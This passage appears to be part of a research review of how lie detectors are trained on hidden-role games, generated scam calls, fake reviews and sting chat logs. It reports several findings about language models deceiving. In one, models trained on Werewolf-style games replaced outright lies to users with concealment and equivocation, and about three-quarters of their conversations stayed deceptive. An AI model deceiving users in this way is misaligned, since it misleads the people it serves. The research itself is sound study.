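In Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Diplomacy, unlike in MACHIAVELLI, a deceiver faces live players who can argue back and share what they have been told. The games also appeal to researchers because they can eventually learn who was lying, either from the rules or from the players. But there is little evidence so far that a detector trained on games would recognise lies told outside them, and some of the tests were too unbalanced to settle the question.

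### Games that reveal the liars

Mafia and Werewolf are nearly the same game. A few players are secretly killers and know who their partners are. At night they eliminate somebody, and by day all the players discuss who the killers are and vote to remove a suspect. In Avalon, players send small teams on quests, and a traitor on the team can secretly make the quest fail. Diplomacy has no secret roles. Each player runs a European power and negotiates privately with the others. Everyone then moves simultaneously, so it is easy to promise an alliance and attack instead.

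People are poor at telling lies from the truth, as Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) point out in *UNIDECOR*, so a panel of students like MentalManip's couldn't label lies reliably. The labels have to come from someone who knows what really happened. In Werewolf that knowledge comes from the roles, and in one dataset of Diplomacy games it came from the players themselves.

Broadcast games can also serve as data. In Box of Lies, a segment of an American talk show, a celebrity describes the contents of a box, truthfully or not, and an opponent decides whether to believe the description. In Bluff the Listener, a radio game, panellists tell funny stories, most of them invented.

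### A traitor's true statements

The Mafiascum dataset covers more than 700 games of Mafia from an internet forum. Each item contains everything one player wrote during a game and is labelled with the player's role. The label is certain, but it doesn't show which of the player's statements are lies. Mafiosi also write things that aren't lies, such as greetings or messages that correctly point out a contradiction.

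In the Diplomacy dataset, senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether it seemed so. Senders marked only about 5% of messages as lies, even though betrayal is a normal part of the game. This makes sense, because other players would soon stop believing someone who lied constantly. The low rate also suggests that if researchers labelled everything a treacherous player wrote as deceptive, most of the labels would be wrong.

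Senders' labels depend on what they consider a lie. Someone who misleads an ally with a carefully chosen truth may mark the message as honest. Language models can make the opposite mistake. For *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play Werewolf and say after each of their statements whether it had been deceptive. The werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), but the villagers labelled 107 of their 150 that way (71%), although villagers have little to hide. Many villagers apparently counted caution as deception.

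Agarwal and colleagues then used these labels to score the other players' suspicions. About 72% of the accusations were correct, but nearly 70% of all statements were labelled "deceptive", so a player who accused everyone would have done almost as well. The paper's figures also conflict. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns and there were 7,320 statements, but the table of results by role covers only 324. The paper is more useful as a warning about self-labelling than as a measurement of how often models lie.

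A third method is to work out the labels from the rules. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, which introduces a benchmark called MIDA. They took 2,360 utterances from videos of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game, and recorded by hand what each player had done during the night. A language model then used this record to label each utterance:

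- True: it follows from what the speaker knew at that moment.
- False: it contradicts what the speaker knew.
- Neutral: neither, as with questions, guesses and opinions.

This definition of a lie is sensible because it doesn't count an honestly mistaken player as a liar. People who checked a fifth of one part of the data left 96.6% of the labels unchanged.

However, the neutral label covers a good deal of deception. For example, a werewolf who asks, "Why is Tom so quiet tonight?" has said nothing false, but he is trying to make the others suspect an innocent man. The rules can settle whether a statement is true only if the night's events confirm or contradict it.

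Accuracy scores also depend heavily on neutral utterances. In the part of MIDA with novice players, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 84.5% of the time. The best of twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, was right 76.4% of the time, although most models did better than that program on macro-F1. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 39% of the statements that were true or false when it could read the earlier conversation, but only 13% when it couldn't. The earlier conversation evidently provides more evidence of a lie than the statement itself.

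Among players of the same game, the amount of lying varied with experience. 18.9% of novices' claims about their own role were false, compared with 51.6% for the more experienced players whose games were on YouTube.

### Fourteen datasets of lies

Velutharambath and Klinger made the broadest comparison of game lies with other lies. They combined 14 English datasets containing 164,085 items. Four datasets come from games, five from online reviews, two from opinion essays, two from interviews and trials, and one from single-sentence statements. The reviews include fake ones that researchers paid people to write.

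The table shows the four games and the courtroom data. The last column gives the F1 score, calculated from the published counts, for a program that labels everything a lie.

| Dataset | Each item | Items | Deceptive | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | One message | 17,289 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Mafiascum | All of one player's posts in a game | 9,676 | 23% | 0.38 |
| Bluff the Listener | One story | 753 | 67% | 0.80 |
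| Box of Lies | One statement | 501 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Courtroom trials | One clip of a hearing | 121 | 50% | 0.67 |

The courtroom data is the closest of these to real-life deception, since the speakers had a lot to lose. But it has only 121 clips of 56 people. Some of the videos came from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Presumably at least some of the labels therefore depend on how a case turned out, and the Innocence Project's work shows that courts make mistakes.

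Velutharambath and Klinger first looked for verbal signs of lying that hold across 14 datasets. They counted words in psychological categories, such as references to oneself or to thinking, measured how hard each text was to read, and calculated how strongly each feature was associated with truth or deception. Earlier research suggested that liars say "I" less, to distance themselves from the lie. In 8 of the datasets, however, the word was associated with deception.

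Words about thinking, such as "believe", were just as unreliable. Liars are thought to use fewer of them, and people who made up stories on Bluff the Listener did (a correlation of 0.17 with truth). In the courtroom, such words correlated with lying instead (0.28). A detector trained on the radio game to use only this sign would have been wrong about the witnesses more often than right.

No feature was consistent across all the domains. Velutharambath and Klinger suggest that a liar's language depends heavily on why they are lying and what they stand to lose. In Diplomacy and Mafiascum, the features barely correlated with deception. Of the 18 features they list as informative in at least three datasets, none had a correlation above 0.10 in Diplomacy or 0.04 in Mafiascum.

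They then ran the cross-corpus test that is missing for film dialogue. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on each of the 14 datasets and tested each trained model on all of them. On all but three datasets, the model trained on that dataset did best. One exception was the courtroom data, where a model trained on another dataset did slightly better, by 0.04. The courtroom model had little chance to learn anything from its roughly 109 training clips.

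Transfer was better between similar datasets, but even there the evidence for it is weak. In one example, a model trained on one set of hotel reviews scored an F1 of 0.76 on another. Training on the second set and testing on the first gave 0.66, while calling every review fake would have given 0.67. The 0.76 may also be no better than calling every review fake. According to the paper's text, only 451 of the 1,492 test reviews are truthful, in which case that approach would score 0.82, but the paper's table gives 451 as the number of deceptive reviews.

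The games also differ too much to form a single domain. When the researchers compared word and letter frequencies, Diplomacy and Mafiascum were fairly similar (0.77, where 1 means identical rankings), but Box of Lies was much further from both (0.42). Bluff the Listener was more like the reviews than the other games, probably because it and the reviews are both monologues.

### Why Diplomacy scored zero

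RoBERTa's F1 for detecting lies was zero on both Diplomacy and Mafiascum. A detector that never flags anything scores zero even if it has learned something about how players lie. RoBERTa seems to have flagged nothing, since its accuracy was 95% on Diplomacy and 77% on Mafiascum, the same as the share of truthful items in each.

A model that trains on data with 95% truthful messages can get most answers right by labelling every message truthful, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. Velutharambath and Klinger propose repeating the rare lies during training so that the two classes are balanced, as they were in the training data for the MACHIAVELLI classifiers.

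Mafiascum's items were also too long for RoBERTa, which can process only about 512 tokens at once. An average item contains about 4,700 words and punctuation marks, so the model would have processed roughly a tenth of what a typical player wrote, and perhaps none of the important lies.

The zeros are therefore weak evidence about transfer from games to real life. A model that never flags anything also scores zero on courtroom testimony, whether or not witnesses lie in the same way as Diplomacy players. But balancing the classes may not be enough to improve the result, because the verbal signs of lying were so weak.

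### Game shows and laboratories

Later research adds video and sound. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on both to describe cues in a speaker's behaviour, explain its reasoning and classify the person as lying or truthful. They used three datasets: DOLOS, from a game show in which people tell true or false stories; Bag-of-Lies, in which volunteers in a laboratory describe pictures; and MU3D, in which they talk about people they like or dislike.

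The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the researchers trained the model on two of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| DOLOS (game show) | 73.2 | 63.5 |
| Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| MU3D (laboratory) | 61.3 | 57.2 |

Accuracy in the last column averages 60.1%. Guessing would be right about half the time, and calling every DOLOS speaker a liar would be right 54% of the time. So some of what the models learn carries over between game shows and laboratories, but not much. Because the training data for each laboratory test also included data from the other laboratory, the results don't show how much the game show data contributed.

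Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips of the television game *To Tell the Truth* from four countries. Three contestants claim to be the same person, and two of them are impostors. The model was right 62.6% of the time on average when it trained and tested on the same country's programme, and 57.7% across countries. Both results are below the 66.7% it would get by calling everyone an impostor. This may be because the clips are too short, at less than four seconds on average.

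The model's best result was 87.8% on the courtroom clips, slightly above the 86.7% an older method had already reached. The paper doesn't specify what the model trained on for this test. If the training clips included other trials, or even the same witnesses, the result is not evidence that training on games transfers to real life. Bian and colleagues, who trained on films and Werewolf, reached only 62.0% on what are evidently the same 121 clips.

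### Training a detector on generated games of Avalon

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to reason about deceivers' intentions rather than look for verbal signs of deception. Their dataset, *AVCORP*, published in November 2026, contains 250 games of Avalon in which language models wrote all the dialogue. Each game has five players, two of them evil, and lasts three to five rounds. One of the good players, the Investigator, has to name both evil players.

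The team built the games in this order:

1. A program chose the traitors and fixed which quests would fail. It then filled in the teams and votes to fit.
2. Each speaker received one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or "truthful misdirection", and a skill level.
3. Two language models wrote competing versions of the discussion, and a third chose the better one and corrected it where necessary.
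4. Another model, which did not know who the traitors were, wrote out the Investigator's reasoning. For every player, this included how suspicious he was and what he seemed to believe. For the strongest suspects, it also covered what they wanted the Investigator to believe.

The written reasoning identified both traitors by the end of 93.2% of games. The team then used 225 of the games to train Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to reproduce the reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers. The best version also learned to name each speaker's tactic.

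The table shows the percentage of games in which each detector named both traitors and nobody else. The human games come from an earlier collection, and the 10% for guessing is calculated from the number of candidates.

| Detector | 25 generated games | 20 human games |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing two names at random | 17 | 10 |
| Untrained, asked for its reasoning | 24 | 40 |
| Untrained, asked for its reasoning and the tactics | 48 | 20 |
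| Best trained version | 72 | 35 |

The trained model solved 18 of the 25 generated games (72%), a strong result for such a small model. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. On human games, the trained model solved 7 of 20. Without training, it solved 4 with the same kind of prompt and 8 with the other kind, so it is hard to say that training helped on these games.

The human games were also harder. They had six players, which left the Investigator with five candidates instead of four. They included special roles such as Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil but has to hide that he knows. Players could reject a proposed team, which never happens in the generated games. The trained model did about four times as well as guessing on generated games and three and a half times as well on human ones, so the fall from 72% to 35% overstates how much worse it did on human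 games.

Saad and colleagues scored each round of the human games separately and emphasise that every trained version did better than the untrained model. The best version raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.58, but accusing all five candidates in every round would score 0.57. The untrained model named too few suspects, and the improvement came mainly from naming more of them. Training also made the model less sensitive to its instructions, which is better evidence that it helped. With a shorter prompt, the best version still solved 6 human games, while the untrained model dropped from 8 to 1.

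The generated games may also have contained clues to a speaker's side that human games lack. Of the 4,000 tactics given to speakers, 86% came from lists reserved for one side. Good players could share evidence but never cherry-pick it, and only evil players could invent a false consensus. A detector that recognised the tactic could therefore usually identify the speaker's side. Real people's tactics don't divide this way. Honest people often cherry-pick evidence, and Merlin has to mislead others even though he is a good player.

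Some of the 72% may also come from logic. If a quest fails, at least one of its members must be evil. A program that used only this rule and guessed among the remaining pairs would solve about 32% of the generated games. A fraud victim has no comparable evidence until the money has gone.

### What players have agreed to

Saad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested AVCORP's detector outside Avalon. Kang and colleagues write that transfer from Werewolf to real deception "remains to be validated", and they warn against using models trained on MIDA in interrogation or hiring. Transfer may be difficult for several reasons.

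People who play games like Werewolf agree to be deceived and probably hope to enjoy lying themselves, so they have no reason to feel guilty or fear arrest. The 14 datasets suggest that the signs of lying depend on the stakes. If so, these games are a poor guide to how people who deceive others for a living behave.

Suspicion is also spread much more evenly in a game than in ordinary life. People normally assume that others are telling the truth, and fraudsters depend on this. In Werewolf everyone is a suspect from the start, so honest players have to defend themselves too. In the games run by Agarwal and colleagues, the other players found the Doctor, who is on the villagers' side, more suspicious on average than the werewolves (61% against 53%). A detector trained on such games would therefore learn from a lot of accusation and denial, but little of the friendly, unsuspicious talk in which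 most fraud takes place.

In hidden-role games, the players know how many traitors there are. AVCORP's Investigator has to decide which two of four people are evil, whereas a bank has to decide whether a caller is a fraudster, when nearly all callers are honest. A model that has learned always to name two suspects would be useless to the bank. Diplomacy is more realistic in this respect because lies are rare and nobody knows when the next one is coming.

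Most hidden-role games take place in front of everyone, so if a werewolf lies about last night, another player may contradict him at once. Fraudsters and abusers try to prevent this by isolating their victims. Diplomacy is again closer to real life, since its negotiations are private and players have time to build trust before they betray it.

But even in Diplomacy the relationship ends with the game. Players don't lose their savings or have to go home with the person who deceived them. Mark's control over Leila depended on months of punishment that she couldn't leave the way a player leaves a game.

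Finally, the labels in these datasets concern deception, so even a perfect lie detector would miss manipulation without lies, such as Irving's guilt trip.

### Whether the reasoning carries over

A model could still perhaps learn a more modest habit from games and use it elsewhere, that of asking what the other person knows, what they want others to believe, and why. These questions help to expose lies in both Werewolf and fraud, though the wording of the lies may differ. A customer who asks why a caller is so keen for her to believe that her account is in danger is doing what AVCORP's Investigator does.

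The best evidence for this comes from *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. The models first imitated winning players, then played thousands of games in which their only goal was to win. The researchers then tested the models on three hidden-role games they had never played.

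The 4-billion-parameter model won 40% of the new games after imitation and 54% after practice. When it played on the honest side, the share of its votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 47% to 64%. Against an opponent it had never met in training, its win rate on the honest side rose from 41% to 57%, but its gains on the deceptive side disappeared. Its skill at catching deceivers therefore generalised better than its skill at deceiving.

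However, much of the improvement came from teamwork, so the model did not necessarily become better at reading people. Players with private information shared it more often, and allies agreed on whom to vote for. Someone alone on the phone with a fraudster has no allies to consult. The gains were also fragile. After a second training run, the model was no better at the new games than it had been after imitation, and in the main run, further practice brought the win rate back down to 45%. Ratings in a separate group of bluffing games did not change significantly.

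Practice in the games changed how the models deceived users in other conversations, but the ability to detect lies did not carry over. He and colleagues tested the models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. Between imitation and the end of practice, outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, while partial lies, in which the model concealed or equivocated, rose from 27% to 45%. The total share of deceptive conversations stayed at about three-quarters.

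The model had changed in the same way during the games, telling fewer lies that the record could disprove and more often accusing players it knew to be innocent. MIDA's rules would label many such accusations neutral, so by that measure the model would seem to have become more honest.

These results make it more plausible that habits learned in games affect behaviour elsewhere, but they concern how models deceive, and no people took part. The obvious test of detection is to give AVCORP's trained model and its untrained original the same real scam conversations, mixed with many more honest ones. Both models are public, although the trained one would need new instructions that don't tell it to expect two traitors.

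## Invented scam conversations and people posing as victims

Testing AVCORP's detector outside Avalon would require real scam conversations, which are hard to obtain. Many researchers instead use conversations in which at least one side is invented. A language model may write both the fraudster and the victim, a paid writer may make up a lie on request, or a volunteer may pose as a victim and wait for a real offender to get in touch. These are all fiction, although they weren't written to entertain. When a volunteer poses as the victim, only the victim's side is invented, because the offender is real and believes the victim is real.

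This material is closer in subject to real manipulation than most films are, but a detector trained on it may still fail to recognise the real thing. In the best-controlled comparison, which used fake book reviews, a detector trained on lies written on request did no better than chance on real lies once it could no longer use the books' subjects as clues.

### Scams written by language models

The Chinese phone calls that Lee and colleagues labelled are based on TeleAntiFraud-28k, a collection that also includes real recordings. Its makers have released only the generated part, so Lee and colleagues haven't yet checked their results on real recordings.

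Some generated conversations imitate real investigations, as in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, while others start from a general description of a scam. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) took the second approach in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, using a system called COVA to produce 3,201 conversations. The conversations simulate phone calls, although "smishing" means fraud by text message. They cover eight scams that often target older Americans, including fake kidnappings, lottery wins and calls from a grandchild in trouble, with about 400 conversations for each.

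COVA generated each conversation in three steps:

1. It gave the fraudster a name, a cover story, a sum to ask for and a level of urgency. In half of the calls he knew nothing about the victim beforehand. In 30% he knew something, such as a name, and in 20% he also knew about the family.
2. It gave the victim an age between 65 and 85, a personality, some awareness of scams and a target outcome, which guided the conversation but didn't guarantee how it would end.
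3. The language model Qwen 2.5 14B played both people in turn, with separate instructions for each, until the conversation reached a natural end.

Lochstampfor and Roy first tried Anthropic's Claude, but its safety training kept it from playing a fraudster adequately. Generated fraudsters therefore talk like the models that can play the role.

The labels record how the victim responded. The victim complied in 534 conversations, rejected the fraudster or insisted on checking in 919, and engaged without fully committing in the other 1,748. Automatic rules assigned the first labels, and an audit found that 49.8% of them were wrong. For example, the rules had treated "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. Better rules replaced 1,594 labels but left 317 doubtful ones unchanged. The researchers checked only 28 conversations by hand, and agreed with the corrected labels in over 90%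 of them.

Lochstampfor and Roy's best detector was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Using counts of words and word pairs along with 28 other features, such as the number of turns, it correctly predicted the outcome of 72.5% of the test conversations. They compare this with 33.3% for guessing among three outcomes, but a program that always chose the most common outcome would have scored about 54%. Without the word counts, XGBoost scored only 56.5%. Two small language models trained on the same conversations scored 69.8%.

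A program that counts words may have an unfair advantage here, because the labels came from rules that look for particular phrases, and word counts can partly recover those rules. "Official" and "hang up" were among the most useful terms.

A more basic problem is that every conversation in COVA is a scam. The 72.5% measures how well a program can tell what the victim did, and doesn't show whether it could tell a scam from an honest call. Lochstampfor and Roy acknowledge that the conversations are all in English and set in America, that they may not capture the emotions of real elderly victims, and that the detectors read each conversation in full instead of following it as it happened.

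The victims are also very articulate. They average 46.5 words per turn, which is a lot for someone answering a call from a stranger. When a supposed bank employee asks 71-year-old Helen for her card number, she eventually answers, "I appreciate your concern and efforts to protect my account, Mr. Stevens," and then proposes visiting her local branch.

*Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) also found ChatGPT's scam calls "unrealistic and coarse", and the researchers wrote 35 by hand, based on patterns in known cases. Current models would probably write better calls than ChatGPT did then. But handwritten calls are limited to what the researchers already know about fraud.

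*Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* deals better with harmless conversations. ChatGPT-4o wrote matching scam and legitimate versions of each kind of exchange, with similar subjects and style, so a detector can't succeed just by reacting to words like "account". Another language model then rated the risk at each turn from 0 to 10. The best of the small models trained on these ratings was off by 1.56 points on average. But people reviewed only some of the ratings, and the 40 test dialogues were also generated, so the result mostly shows that one model can learn to reproduce another's ratings.

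### Lies written to order

*Fake opinion detection* (Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues, 2020) compares real and invented book reviews more carefully than anyone has compared real and invented scams. A fake review is a lie told for money, so it is a reasonable substitute for a scam, though much shorter and simpler.

Fornaciari and colleagues could identify real fake reviews because newspapers had reported in 2011 and 2012 on a woman called Sandra Parker, who had written reviews for pay, and on authors who had bought them. They collected 776 Amazon reviews, including Parker's own and the five-star reviews of books by four authors who had admitted paying for praise. For comparison, they took 776 five-star reviews of books by writers such as Rudyard Kipling and Stephen King, who had no need to buy reviews.

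They then paid crowdworkers to write 1,552 fake reviews of the same books. The workers had to make each review realistic, positive and at least 750 characters long, and spend about five minutes on it.

Every detector in the table was tested on the real fakes and genuine reviews from Amazon. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real fakes and genuine reviews | 89.6% |
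| Crowdworkers' fakes about the suspect books, and genuine reviews of the famous books | 75.8% |
| Crowdworkers' fakes and genuine reviews, all about the famous books | 50.8% |

Replacing real fake reviews with invented ones lowered the detector's score from 89.6% to 75.8%. Even 75.8% overstates its ability to spot fakes, because the fake reviews in both training and testing were about the suspect books, while the genuine reviews were about famous ones. The detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising what a book was about. The 89.6% may be inflated for the same reason.

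When all the training reviews were about the famous books, this shortcut disappeared. The detector flagged 37% of the real fakes and 36% of the genuine reviews, so it was useless for telling them apart.

The earlier detector had probably learned to recognise crowdworkers. In another experiment, Fornaciari and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish crowdworkers' fake reviews from real-world fake reviews of the same books, and it was right 85.9% of the time. The crowdworkers' reviews were longer on average, which may have helped, but the two kinds of fake were clearly not interchangeable.

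The labels aren't perfect, since some of the four authors' five-star reviews may have come from sincere admirers. But Mukherjee and colleagues had reported a similar failure in 2013, when detectors trained on crowdsourced fakes performed close to chance on Yelp reviews. Their labels came from Yelp's secret filter, so Fornaciari and colleagues had more reliable labels.

If a language model writes the scams in a training set and real people supply the harmless chats, a detector could easily score well by recognising the model's writing style. Having the same model write both removes this shortcut, but the detector may still learn what scams look like in generated text rather than in real life.

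Evidence from outside the text also helped. Fornaciari and colleagues gave the detector trained on real fakes three extra clues: whether another review had appeared within two days, whether Amazon had a record of the reviewer buying the book, and whether the reviewer used a real name. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.0%. A scam detector could use similar clues, such as whether the caller's number belongs to the bank.

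### Adults posing as children

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Researchers can seldom obtain or share real victims' messages. Many have instead used chat logs from Perverted Justice, an American organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children online and passed evidence to the police. It published the logs after the offenders were convicted.

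These logs supplied the offenders' chats for a 2012 contest run by PAN, which organises shared tasks in text analysis. According to PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), entrants had to pick out the offenders from all the users in a collection of chats, then find the lines that most clearly showed their behaviour. The organisers added many chats without offenders, including sexual conversations between adults. This was sensible because a program could otherwise have succeeded by flagging any mention of sex.

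The offenders' messages in these logs are real, which is an advantage over a film script or a generated call. But people adapt to whoever they are talking to, so the volunteers' replies affected what the offenders wrote. The police tapes of telephone fraud and the emails from rental fraudsters have the same weakness, because investigators and researchers posed as the victims.

Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, checked how well posed victims stand in for real ones. They compared 60 chat logs with convicted offenders: 20 involved real victims, 20 involved volunteers and 20 involved police officers posing as children. Two people labelled the stages and tactics in each log, and the three groups differed significantly. Sixty logs is a small sample, and the police logs were rarely complete, but earlier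 psychological research had predicted differences for several reasons:

- Volunteers and officers want evidence for a conviction. Ringenberg's dissertation, *The DVL in the Details*, explains that they may not start a sexual conversation or suggest a meeting, so they often respond positively where a child would probably feel uncomfortable. Their chats also tend to be shorter and more direct.
- Stings may catch different offenders. Volunteers had to refuse requests for pictures or video, and offenders who wanted these quickly would move on to someone else. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) notes that such offenders are therefore almost absent from the logs.
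- The volunteers played vulnerable children. *Generating A Crowdsourced Conversation Dataset to Combat Cybergrooming* (2024) points out that the logs don't show how offenders respond to a child who resists. They also date from 2004 to 2016, so the language is old.

Grooming is often slower and less explicit than it is in these logs, so a detector trained on them might miss the slow building of trust, when a warning would be most useful.

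Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, trained separate classifiers on chats with real victims, volunteers and officers. Each classifier read four messages at a time and rated the risk as moderate, significant or severe. These levels were based on how many tactics human labellers had found. The RoBERTa classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.67 for real victims, 0.60 for volunteers and 0.71 for officers. For significant risk, the F1 was 0.43 for real victims and 0.27 for volunteers.

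The volunteers' chats were the hardest to classify, which may seem odd if they are more explicit. Bihani and Rayz attribute this to misspellings, abbreviations and coded language. About 31% of the words in the volunteers' chats were outside the classifier's vocabulary, compared with 21% in the real victims' chats. Old chat-room slang could account for some of the difference.

Bihani and Rayz trained and tested each classifier on the same group, so these scores don't show how well a detector trained on volunteers' chats would work for real children. They had the data for the more useful test of training on the volunteers' chats and testing on the victims'. The volunteers' logs are still widely used. The review *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025) lists 16 works that used them and warns that the logs may not reflect real grooming.

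### A detector that caught 126 of 128 scams

Results for detecting real fraud are more encouraging. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* introduces ConScamBench-278, a benchmark of 128 scam conversations and 150 harmless ones. Of the scams, 110 came from public sources and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. The researchers hadn't trained their detector on any of them. The detector uses DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose language model, to keep a running summary of the conversation and decide every few messages whether it is a scam.

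The detector caught 126 of the 128 scams, including 108 of the 110 from public sources and all 18 written by ChatGPT. The two it missed contained few signs of a scam. One read like an ordinary friendly chat and never reached a request for money, and the other ended soon after a message to a supposedly wrong number. Two misses are too few to show that scams written by ChatGPT are easier to detect.

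The "real" scams have some limits. Some came from forums for people who deliberately waste fraudsters' time, so their victims were posing too. All 110 were already public, so DeepSeek may have been trained on some of them. They are also short, with a median of about 15 messages.

A second test used much longer conversations from LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 romance scams from 2021 to 2025. Fraudsters posing as soldiers, doctors, celebrities and others had written to the person who compiled it. The researchers truncated each conversation before the fraud succeeded or came to light, leaving a median of 469 messages. The detector flagged all 83 conversations, half of them by the sixth message.

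LoveFraud02 has no harmless conversations, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A program that flagged every message from a stranger would also catch all 83, and sooner. An alarm after six messages might mean that the detector recognised a fraudster's script, or only that it flags any stranger who starts chatting.

The long conversations did show how much a short excerpt can leave out. When the same language model was given only the last six messages, it detected just 48% of the romance scams, although these excerpts often ended right after the fraudster had asked for money. MentalManip's film dialogues are also about six messages long. The model detected 61% of the shorter ConScamBench-278 scams from their last six messages.

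The detector's complex design mattered less. When DeepSeek read each ConScamBench-278 conversation in full and answered once, it caught 124 scams and raised two false alarms, while the full detector caught 126 and raised four. The running summary is useful mainly because it can warn someone during the conversation and costs less when the conversation is long.

### Honest conversations that resemble scams

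Four false alarms among 150 harmless conversations is a false positive rate of 2.7%. But 135 of the 150 came from general collections of dialogue, with small talk, travel bookings and bargaining. It isn't hard to tell a restaurant booking from a romance scam. Much of this dialogue is also invented. In MultiWOZ, for example, paid workers played tourists and booking clerks.

The researchers wrote the other 15 harmless conversations, such as a genuine fraud alert from a bank, to resemble scams. In their error analysis, they attribute the four false alarms to conversations of this kind. If all four came from these 15, the false positive rate was 27% on these and zero on the other harmless conversations.

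Legitimate conversations that resemble scams are the harder test because they share a scam's subject and often its tactics. A real bank may call unexpectedly, claim authority, ask for proof of identity and say the matter is urgent. As with honest selling, the difference may not appear in the conversation itself. People would also most want a detector's advice in these conversations.

The researchers therefore wrote 76 more harmless conversations, about subjects such as job offers, gift cards and relatives who need money. They left out links, phone numbers and brand names, so the detector had to rely on the conversation itself. It wrongly flagged five (6.6%), including two of the ten in which a stranger had texted the wrong number and kept chatting. With only 76 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

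At either rate, most alarms could still be false. If 1% of a user's conversations are scams, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 scams in 10,000 conversations. With a false positive rate of 2.7%, it would also raise 264 false alarms, so about 27% of its alarms would be correct. At 6.6%, it would raise about 651 false alarms, and only 13% of its alarms would be correct. MiniCPM3-4B, the detector trained on film and web video, would do far worse at the same prevalence.

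The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for everyday use. That seems too confident, because they wrote every look-alike to end innocently, and real strangers may never explain themselves.

People also struggle to recognise harmless conversations. In the same study, 100 volunteers judged 12 conversations without help. They recognised scams 73.5% of the time, but called harmless conversations safe only 49.5% of the time, with "not sure" counted as wrong.

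Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, found the same weakness in phone calls. They had five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, judge Chinese calls after every turn. Some calls were recordings from public video sites, and the rest were synthetic. The synthetic honest calls deliberately included suspicious words.

All five models caught at least 98% of the scams in both the recorded and the synthetic calls. They raised few or no false alarms on the recorded calls, but the published scores imply that four of the five flagged roughly 30% to 40% of the honest synthetic calls. One model, for example, flagged a call in which an airline's agent mentioned "payment" while changing a customer's flight. Letting the models answer "uncertain" reduced the false alarms, though they then missed up to 10% of the scams.

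The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the honest calls, rather than from synthetic calls being harder than real ones. Recordings of real people dealing with their banks might have caused just as many false alarms.

### Training on real, generated and mixed scams

No published study appears to have trained the same scam detector separately on real conversations, generated ones and a mix of both, then tested all three versions on real calls. The fake-review experiments come closest, but they compared only real and invented lies.

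Shen and colleagues reproduce some earlier test results that compare real and synthetic scams. The same five models read each call in full and gave one answer. The table shows the percentage of scams they caught.

| Model | Recorded scams | Synthetic scams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 98 |
| GLM4 | 93 | 86 |
| Doubao | 72 | 94 |
| ERNIE | 87 | 97 |

Four of the five models caught more of the synthetic scams than the recorded ones. Doubao missed 28% of the recorded scams but only 6% of the synthetic ones. These models are old, and the difference largely disappeared when they judged the calls turn by turn. Still, a bank that had tested Doubao only on synthetic calls would have badly underestimated how many scams it would miss.

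Special training for scam detection may also matter less than it once did. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected real scams in several formats and found that general-purpose language models handled unfamiliar scams better than models trained on scam examples. The ConScamBench-278 detector had no special training either. If this pattern holds, invented conversations will be more useful for testing detectors than for training them, and their realism will matter just as much.

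South Korea, at least, has the material for a proper comparison of real and invented scams. The dataset in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) includes 14,030 real phone-scam conversations from the national police. To reduce false alarms, it also includes dialogues in which genuine officers call members of the public, based on examples from real investigators. Anyone with access to the police conversations could have a language model write an equal number of scams, then train one detector on the real scams, one on the invented scams and one on half of each set. They could then test all three on real scams and honest police calls left out of the training.

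## Experiments that measure whether people were influenced

In fiction, the writer decides whether manipulation works. Othello believes Iago because Shakespeare wrote him that way, so a label marking one of Iago's remarks as manipulative records how the remark looks to a reader, not whether it would change anyone's mind. Labels on web videos and generated scams have the same limitation. To measure influence, researchers have to ask people what they believe, expose them to an attempt at manipulation, and ask again.

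Several teams have run experiments of this kind with chatbots as the manipulators. So far, the tactics that labellers look for have poorly predicted how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs, although the tactics are also hard to measure.

### A chatbot with a hidden goal

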